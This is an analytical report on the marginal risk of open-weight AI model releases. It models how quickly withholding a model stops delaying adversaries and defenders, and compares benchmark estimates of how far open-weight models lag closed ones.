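Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from resources people already have, so evaluators need a baseline to measure it. Zhang notes that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish. A new open-weight model might add a great deal compared with textbooks and a search engine, no capability but a lot of privacy compared with the best closed model, and almost nothing compared with last month's open-weight model. Two developers could test equally capable models against different baselines and report opposite conclusions.

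Marginal risk can also be misleading when there are several substitutes. Suppose two hypothetical models, Heron and Ibis, can each help the same person make the same weapon. Deleting every copy of one would change nothing because the other would remain, so each has a marginal risk of zero given the other. But the danger would disappear if both were deleted, so it would be a mistake to add the two zeros and conclude that open-weight models pose no risk.

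Marginal risk is therefore a good guide to whether one more release matters, or whether it is worth trying to get an old one taken down. Spending on defences should instead reflect everything attackers can do with all the models they have.

Any answer also depends on which attacker we are considering. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. One person with a laptop may have only one way to get a capability that a well-funded group with years to spare could get in many ways.

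People asked similar questions about publication long before open-weight models. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between software and war. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders, because its flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers can fix the ones people report. An army that published the locations of its mines would help the enemy and learn little from outsiders. On this view, the effect of publishing AI research depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place.

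### A half-life for each actor

In the preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) expresses both questions as rates. He starts with a laboratory deciding whether to publish a model that is useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, others will still get an adequate substitute eventually. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary, build their own model or use a rival's release.

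Nobody knows in advance when this will happen, so Commey treats the waiting time T as random. He gives each group a constant rate λ (lambda), so that in any short period a group that has no substitute yet is as likely to find one as in any other period of the same length. The probability that it still has none after t years is then

Pr(T > t) = e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years.

Next, compare publishing with withholding. Let q be the useful capability that the model gives the group. If the laboratory publishes, Commey's basic model gives the group q immediately. If it withholds, the group has q at time t only if it has found a substitute by then, which has probability 1 − e^(−λt). The difference is what publication adds at time t:

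q − q × (1 − e^(−λt)) = q × e^(−λt)

Commey stops there, but the half-life follows directly. The added capability is half its starting value when e^(−λh) = 1/2, which gives

h = ln 2 / λ

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The half-life is constant, as in radioactive decay, only because Commey assumed a constant rate.

For illustration, he uses a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for "distributed defenders", such as small organisations and independent programmers who maintain software. He adds a group of opportunists who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, and considers the case where their rate is close to zero.

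| Group | Assumed rate per year | Half-life | Added capability left after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 8.8 months | 39% | 6% |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 11.9 months | 50% | 12% |
| Opportunists with no other route | about 0 | none | about 100% | about 100% |

For any single actor, the loss still happens all at once, as it did for the company that stopped needing Heron on the day Ibis appeared. The curve is smooth because it averages over the dates on which the loss might happen.

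If the rates were right, a release would stop making a difference soonest for the most capable attackers. After three years, nearly all the capability it still added would go to opportunists and a few slow defenders. This is a problem for arguments about old weights that focus on hostile states. Commey finds that if a state already has a substitute, withholding the model does not change that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a tool. Withholding would then have to be justified by the other misuse or lasting losses it prevents.

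Whether publication helps defenders more than adversaries depends on how useful the model is to each group (q), as well as on the order of the groups. Commey's baseline makes the model slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). On those numbers, publication adds more capability to adversaries for about the first seven months and more to defenders after that. In another of Commey's cases, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, at rates of 1.5 and 0.2. After a year, publication would then add 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

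The rates for separate routes add up, so the half-life depends on what other developers do. Suppose that 0.50 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 comes from the chance that a foreign company publishes a comparable model, and the remaining 0.45 from theft and everything else. If foreign companies stopped publishing, the half-life of the same release would rise from 8.8 months to 18.5.

The assumption that opportunists have no other route is doubtful for open-weight models. Opportunists can download the next comparable release as easily as they downloaded this one, and the access effect should eventually also make such models cheap to train. Their rate stays near zero only if developers as a group stop publishing models at that level. Otherwise, the old release stops making a difference to opportunists when the next one arrives. The row of 100% figures is best read as the effect of only one company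 publishing.

A released model may also become more important to opportunists some time after it comes out. Commey assumes that a released model's default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, while sophisticated users remove them. If someone republishes a version without safeguards that is just as easy to use, the deterrent presumably weakens. A formula that starts at full value and can only fall cannot represent this later increase.

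The curve rests on other simplifying assumptions. Commey assumes that groups find substitutes independently, but one event can supply many groups at once. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, a state agency and a student could both download it that day. Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or not. A model might be good enough for finding flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion, so the same release could have different half-lives for the two tasks. Finally, the formula assumes that groups find substitutes at a constant rate, but falling training costs should make substitutes easier to get each year. If they do, a release's added value would fall slowly at first and then faster than the formula predicts.

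### Whether a head start is long enough

A laboratory can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Commey assumes that these defenders finish putting their protection in place at a random time with rate μ (mu), that an adversary finds a substitute at rate λ, and that publication comes after τ (tau) years. The head start succeeds if the defenders finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before publication. The probability is

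μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversary in a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody has won before publication.

In one of Commey's examples, μ is 0.5, so defenders take two years on average to deploy. The adversary's rate is 4, so it waits three months on average for a substitute, and the defenders get a one-year head start. The fraction is 0.5 / 4.5, or 0.111, and the bracket is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989. Their product is 0.110, so the head start succeeds about 11.0% of the time. Extending it would hardly help, because even an unlimited head start would succeed only 11.1% of the time. Defenders who want better odds have to deploy faster or make substitutes harder to get.

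The same formula can roughly test whether a six-month lead is enough time to prepare. In Commey's baseline, defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 a year, or in about five months on average, against an adversary with a rate of 0.95. A six-month lead then gives them a 60% chance of finishing in time. For defenders as slow as those in the example above, the chance is about 18%. The value of the lead therefore depends heavily on the speed of defence, which Papadatos and Delangue disagree about. The formula also describes only one typical deployment. If the selected defenders protect only a tenth of the vulnerable systems, the rest may still be exposed to the release for years.

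All these rates are assumptions that Commey says he chose for illustration. He also puts them into a larger model that weighs misuse against the benefits of access, and runs it on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards comes out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, keeping the model under the laboratory's control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions Commey tests. The share for laboratory control falls to 7.7% when he narrows the range and rises to 32.3% when he widens it. The results are therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for choosing a policy.

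Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long it takes different kinds of defenders to get one they can legally use, and what it costs
- how long defenders take to turn access to a model into tested protection that is in place
- how many attackers only easy public access would enable, and how much harm they would do
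- how much extra defensive work broader access produces, and whether it is cheaper to turn capability into attacks or into protection
- how often providers' controls block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems meanwhile

Some of these may be measurable. A security agency could record how long organisations take to install fixes, and providers could record how often they refuse legitimate requests. The time a hostile group takes to find a substitute is much harder to observe, because the group has a strong incentive to hide it.

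The lag between closed and open-weight models can't replace these numbers, even where AISI and others have measured it carefully. The lag ends when a comparable model becomes public, which may be well before a particular person can use it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and recommends running it on at least 64 AI processors. A government laboratory with a large computing centre could have used it that week as a substitute for some older model, but a small hospital would still have lacked one.

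## Benchmark measurements of the gap between open and closed models

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that testers give to many models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to measure how far major open-weight releases since 2024 lagged behind closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days earlier.

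The lag at that score will always be 64 days. But people usually want to know how far open models trail today, so they count back from today's date, and that lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. No one had by 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Analysts who record the lag only on release days therefore measure it at its lowest. If an open-weight model came out every six months, each three months behind at release, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next release and average six.

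### Epoch AI's three months and four months

Epoch AI has published two estimates, based on its ECI, of how far open models trail closed ones. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged 3.5 months, which Epoch AI's headline gives as three, and the score gap averaged 7 points. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag averaged four months and the score gap averaged 8 points.

The difference between the two estimates is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The 90% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the second estimate of four months. Epoch AI also changed its method. It averaged the first lag over score levels and the second over days, which gives more weight to long waits between open releases. The lag also varied widely around these averages. An open model took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer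 of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

The two figures for the gap in 2026, 8 ECI points and four months, seem inconsistent. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that the frontier rises by 14 to 15 ECI points a year, and at that rate 8 points is 6.4 to 6.9 months of progress.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. ECI scores are uncertain because they depend on which benchmark results are available, so Epoch AI recalculates every model's score on many random samples of its results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. The score gap is one score subtracted from another, with no allowance for ties. When Epoch AI doesn't count ties, it gets six months, which is close to what the score gap implies.

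Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, shows how much the rule matters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2, but its error range overlaps heavily with that of Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 beat it in 5% of samples, the lag would be only about two and a half months, counted from 5 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed GPT-5.2 Pro.

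The score gap can also change while the lag stays almost the same. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6 points behind the best closed model. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points while the lag grew by only three days.

Progress is also too uneven to convert points into months at a fixed rate. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the 7-point gap it had measured to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. In May 2026, it compared an 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Some of that difference is noise in the index. By May, Epoch AI had recalculated its scores with new benchmark results, and o3 and GPT-5 were less than 3 points apart.

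Six months is the better estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to match a given closed one, because the four-month figure counts a tie as a match even if the open model would usually lose. The four-month figure is a reasonable estimate of how recent a closed model has to be before the data clearly show that it is better.

### Public tests and private ones

The questions in many benchmarks are public, and often the answers are too. If these end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Testers call this contamination. A developer can get a similar effect by training the model on many tasks that closely resemble the test. Either way, the score rises by more than the model's general ability does.

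Closed and open developers can both train for public benchmarks, and this distorts the measured lag only if one group does it more. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers may train harder for the public ones. If so, public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. For most of the benchmarks, it set thresholds at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This produced about 110 measurements. In 2026, the lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

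The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat overstated. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use a copy of its open model hosted by another company. If that company has set it up badly, the model scores lower than it should. Closed models may also have had an advantage, because OpenAI had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's interface has to send the developer the questions. If this access raised closed models' scores, they would seem to reach each level earlier than they did, which would lengthen the apparent lag.

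Few benchmarks test every important model, so the analysis dropped a measurement if an untested model would probably have changed the answer. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of those judgements, and the human analysts overruled some of them. The numbers are therefore rough, but the difference between four to six months and eight to ten months is large and in the direction expected from contamination.

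Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a September 2026 benchmark that asks models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models also trailed on this test, by about seven months. Developers presumably had less reason to train for furniture assembly than for the well-known coding and mathematics tests.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how much the choice of tests can affect the gap between open and closed models. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 30 April, gave scores of 54 for the best open-weight models and 60 for the best closed model. In mid-July, Kimi K3 scored 57, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests, and in September the gap was 9 points, with Kimi K3 at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. After another change to the tests, the gap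 in late November was 18 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

Kimi K3 lost 13 points between July and September although its weights didn't change, so scores from different editions of the index can't be compared. The gap widened partly because closed models improved and partly because new tests suit the open models less well. The company's methodology page marks which tests are private and lists four categories that each count for a quarter of the score: knowledge work, coding, science and a general group.

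Raschka used the company's separate Progress Index because it keeps a common scale over time. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months (93 days) behind on 3 December, within days of the 18-point gap measured on the other index. The 18 points are the distance to Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model by then, while the 93 days are counted from the date the older Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level. Readers might conclude from the 18 points alone that open models had collapsed, or from the 93 days alone that little had changed since July, when Kimi K3 came out 95 days behind.

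### Whether open models are catching up

Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared open and closed models by time horizon instead of percentage score. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons by giving models tasks that it has also timed people on. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and found that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models were about 4.4 months behind.

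Mozilla also estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models' 4.4-month lag was equal to 4.4 / 5.5, or 0.8, of a doubling, and it was shrinking by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 of a doubling, each month. Open models would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. But this projection depends almost entirely on the difference between two fitted growth rates. If closed models were doubling every four months instead, open models would need more than 14 years to close the same 4.4-month lag. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

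In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also think the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. The current era is that of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In this era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

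The analysts conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era. Three eras aren't many to base a trend on, especially when the analysts choose where each begins, and the drop from 8.5 months to six is well short of halving. Kimi K3 also scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks generally.

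Analysts who use different tests get different lags for the same models. In the 17-benchmark analysis, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of o1-preview's thresholds in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months (130 days), which matches Raschka's figure. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points short, so they measured the lag to the updated version of May 2025, which made it twice as long. Estimates also differ for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. yaroslavvb uses an index built around tests that are hard for 2026 models and puts V3 9.8 months behind, level with Claude 3 Opus. Cloutier and colleagues use tests from V3's own time and put it almost level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

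Dborin (2026) showed in *Prediction* that extrapolating a trend in one index is risky. In June he fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the result, so he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag across them had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and much of the improvement in the index had come from coding. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

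The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Mozilla's July report has a similar pattern in score gaps. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives Mozilla's figures as 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August, almost zero in February 2025 and 3.3 by mid-2026. The gap probably reached a low point in early 2025, but later evidence is too mixed to show whether open models are catching up or falling further behind.

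These figures describe open models running on large servers, which most of the best ones require. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Someone with one desktop machine therefore faces a longer lag than someone with a large server.

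### Distillation from closed models

One reason for short lags is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. A closed developer may spend a lot of money learning how to make a model reason well. Once the model is on sale, a rival can send it millions of questions and train on the answers, which costs much less than making the same discoveries independently. Cloutier and colleagues think distillation and ordinary reverse-engineering of leading developers' work help explain why each lead has been temporary.

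In September 2026, Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That month the FBI and two other US agencies also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. Mozilla's report describes the allegation about Kimi K3 as "asserted, and unshown".

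Better evidence would come from seeing what happens when distillation becomes harder. A Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, describes something like this. Unnamed people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that defences against distillation had slowed both companies, and one said that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta instead. If that is right, distillation was helping them a good deal, and one closed developer can't stop it alone, because a rival can distil another developer's good model instead.

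Unlike contamination, distillation doesn't necessarily make the measured lag wrong, because a model that learned to write software from Claude's answers can still write software. It might inflate scores somewhat if developers mostly collect answers to questions like those in benchmarks. It also makes past lags a poor guide to future ones, since they depend partly on access that closed developers are trying to cut off. New defences against distillation don't affect weights that are already public, because every copy contains what the model learned.

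### Models that developers keep to themselves

Every lag above starts from the day a closed model became public or its score was published, but the developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Claude Fable 5.

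Amazon's open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December 2026 and scored about as well as Fable 5, which had been public for 175 days. Counting from mid-February instead gives a gap of 289 days, or nine and a half months. Epoch AI accepts that its own estimates of the gap may also be too low, because leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

Which starting date to use depends on the purpose. The public date is right for a company choosing between products, since it only cares what it can buy. The private date is a better start for the adaptation buffer if the developer warns people or gives them early access, because they can then begin preparing for new dangers sooner. If the developer tells nobody, the extra months don't help outsiders prepare. To compare how quickly two companies can build the same thing, we would also have to subtract the time the open developer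 took to publish its finished model.

### Could the lag reach nine months?

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind. It attributed a current lag of three to six months to Mozilla and argued that new limits on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation could lengthen it. The article doesn't give a calculation for the nine-month estimate or say who made it. In support, it describes a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a gap in general intelligence, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only cyber skills.

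The Reuters report gives the claim some basis. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for data centres outside the United States that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and the rule could delay that model until early 2027 or later. Reuters gives no figure for the lag.

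Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation mainly affect post-training, and so the smaller updates between big releases. Limits on computing affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thinks the effect will vary by company, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres while others mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so benchmark results from 2026 can't yet show the full effect of the US curbs.

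If no open model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag on Raschka's measure will pass nine months at the start of June 2027. Moonshot's next flagship might not arrive until about then, according to Reuters' source, but Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and every other open developer would also have to fail to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro for the lag to get that long. Nine months is therefore plausible as a temporary peak, but much less well supported as a new average.

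A setback for Chinese developers is also not quite the same as a setback for open weights. The estimate of six and a half months in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, for example, compares Chinese models with American ones, and some of China's best models are closed. American companies also publish weights. On 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the new rule doesn't stop Amazon from using its own chips. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would at first grow to about six months, then depend on how quickly companies like Amazon improved.

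### The estimates compared

| Measure | Period | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months, 7 points | Wide uncertainty, from 1.1 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without ties; 8 points | Training for public tests may flatter open models |
| 17-benchmark analysis, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months | Contamination; some developers report their own scores |
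| 17-benchmark analysis, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months | Poor hosting of open models may lower their scores |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent benchmarks | November 2025 to mid-2026 | 4.8–6 months | Times only two closed models |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 | Measures the lag only on release days |
| Dborin, 18 benchmarks | 2024 to June 2026 | Just under 5 months | An average that hides large differences between tests |
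| Mozilla's time-horizon fit, reported by Tom's Hardware | To September 2026 | 4.4 months | Depends on fitted trends; Mozilla campaigns for open models |
| 80,000 Hours, dozens of tests | Late 2026 | 6.5 months | Compares China with the US, rather than open with closed |
| Intelligence Index score gap | July to November 2026 | 3 points, then 9, then 18 | The tests changed between readings |
| Raschka, Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | One index, and only publicly available closed models |
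| Forecast in Tom's Hardware | After November 2026 | Up to 9 months | No stated method or named source |

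## How fast a single release falls behind after publication

An open-weight model falls further behind each time the frontier advances. If the frontier's time horizon grows exponentially, the model's time horizon shrinks exponentially as a fraction of it. The model tends to lose its rank among open models sooner, since a leading release usually stays in first place for about two months. Meanwhile, other developers find cheaper ways to do what the model does, which gives more people access to the same abilities.

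### A half-life equal to the frontier's doubling time

Suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months. If it is F(0) on the day of a release, then after t months it is

F(t) = F(0) × 2^(t/D)

The released model's own horizon, M, stays the same. As a share of the frontier's horizon, it is

M / F(t) = (M / F(0)) × (1/2)^(t/D)

This is the decay formula with D in place of h, so the share has a half-life of D. The half-life does not depend on the starting share M / F(0), so a release that starts level with the frontier and one that starts far behind both lose half their share in D months.

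METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time-horizon doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Later estimates fall between the last two figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives four months. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a figure of 3.6 months from The Information for METR's November 2026 update.

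If a release trails the frontier by L months when it comes out, its share starts at (1/2)^(L/D) and falls to (1/2)^((L + t)/D) after t months. The table uses a lag of four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026.

| Doubling time | Share after a year, if level at release | Share at release, if four months behind | The same release a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.8% | 39% | 2.2% |
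| 3.6 months | 9.9% | 46% | 4.6% |
| 4 months | 12.5% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 131 days | 14% | 52% | 7.6% |
| 196 days | 28% | 65% | 18% |

For example, the frontier might handle 16-hour tasks on release day and the new open-weight model 8-hour tasks. If the frontier's task length doubled every four months, it would reach 128 hours a year later, which is more than three working weeks. The open-weight model could still do 8-hour tasks, a sixteenth as long as the frontier's.

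METR's data allow a rough check against a real model. GPT-4 is closed, but it is the oldest model that METR re-tested. It came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days later, in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes, so GPT-4's horizon was by then 1.1% of the newer model's. That share halved every 151 days on average, compared with 131 days for the fitted trend. The half-life is exact only for a smooth curve, and real models can start above or below it.

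### How far to trust the time-horizon figure

The half-life stays constant only if the doubling time does, and METR's three figures suggest that progress has sped up. It may be speeding up again. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier's time horizon began doubling twice as fast, a half-life of four months would fall to two, and a year-old release would keep a sixty-fourth of its starting share instead of an eighth.

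The evidence for a speed-up comes from one company, so it supports only limited conclusions. METR measured the speed-up partly with Anthropic's own benchmark index, which may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The 3.6-month figure published two weeks later is only slightly shorter than four months.

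An old model's time horizon can also change after release. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with two sets of evaluation software and measured a horizon of 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 with the other, partly because the scaffolds differed. If the frontier horizon doubled every D months and better scaffolds doubled the old model's horizon every E months, the old model's horizon as a share of the frontier's would halve every 1 / (1/D − 1/E) months. With D at four months and E at twelve, the share would halve every six months instead of every four.

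A more basic problem is that METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models accurately. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That estimate is accurate only if there are enough long tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other times are estimates. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

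Near the top of the range, the result depends more on how analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress, so it barely changes how far behind an old release seems. The uncertainty range matters more, since its upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of nearly five months of progress.

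METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The exponential trend continued, and Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did much worse at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

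A release may fall behind more slowly on work that can't be checked automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks its models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though it still expects the length of tasks models can complete to differ enormously between kinds of work. The evidence for the half-life of about four months is strongest for self-contained software tasks with clear right answers.

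### Why ECI points don't halve

The same calculation doesn't work with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers more models and a wider range of tests, because ECI has no true zero. A horizon of zero minutes would mean that a model can't do any task, but an ECI of zero is just a point on a scale. An ECI score of 20 therefore doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 10, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

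A half-life calculated from percentages of the frontier model's score would depend on where Epoch AI set the zero of its scale. In its table, GPT-4 scores 126.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three years later, scores 159.4, so GPT-4 has 79% of the frontier score. If Epoch AI had subtracted 120 from every score, the scale would work just as well and the models would rank in the same order, but GPT-4 would have 15%.

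Differences in ECI are meaningful, so we can still say how many points a release loses. The frontier rises by 14 to 15 points a year, so a release that starts 8 points behind should be 22 or 23 points behind a year later. The gap grows by about the same amount each year, so the decline has no half-life. Converting points into time horizons would require a further assumption about how the two are related. Forecasters have used ECI to extend METR's trend, and Naam thinks the results greatly overestimate what models can do in real research.

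### How long the leading open model stays in front

Most open-weight releases never become the best open model. Of the 324 open-weight models yaroslavvb tracked up to June 2026, only 23 had beaten every earlier one on the same edition of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. His list goes back to 2023, so a new leader appeared every two months or less on average.

ECI scores and release dates give a more detailed picture of one year.

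| Best open-weight model by ECI | Release date | ECI | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | no successor in this list |

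The five models that have lost the record held it for a median of 58 days. Epoch AI's table has no access information for GLM-5.1, and leaving that model out would raise the median to about 70 days. Any record-setter missing from the list would shorten the time between records. The error ranges of neighbouring models overlap, so some of these changes of record-holder may not be real. Kimi K2 Thinking missed the record by 0.2 points in November 2025, and slightly different benchmark results would have ended Qwen3's long run 25 days earlier.

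The leading model differs on other indexes. GLM-4.7 never held first place by ECI, but *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that it was the best open model when Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 of its index. Rankings also differ between editions of the same index. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis had Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied at 54, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. In the edition that yaroslavvb used in June, V4 Pro must have scored higher than Kimi K2.6, because it came out a few days later and set a new record.

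The ECI list is hard to extend into the summer because GLM-5.2 had no ECI score when *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post that charts the index, appeared. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 took the lead in mid-June, and Kimi K3 passed it about six weeks later. By late October, GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the top scores among published weights, so Kimi K3 had lost first place within three months, though a change of tests may have contributed. Mixing indexes is untidy, but adding these two periods in first place to the five from ECI leaves the median at 57 or 58 days.

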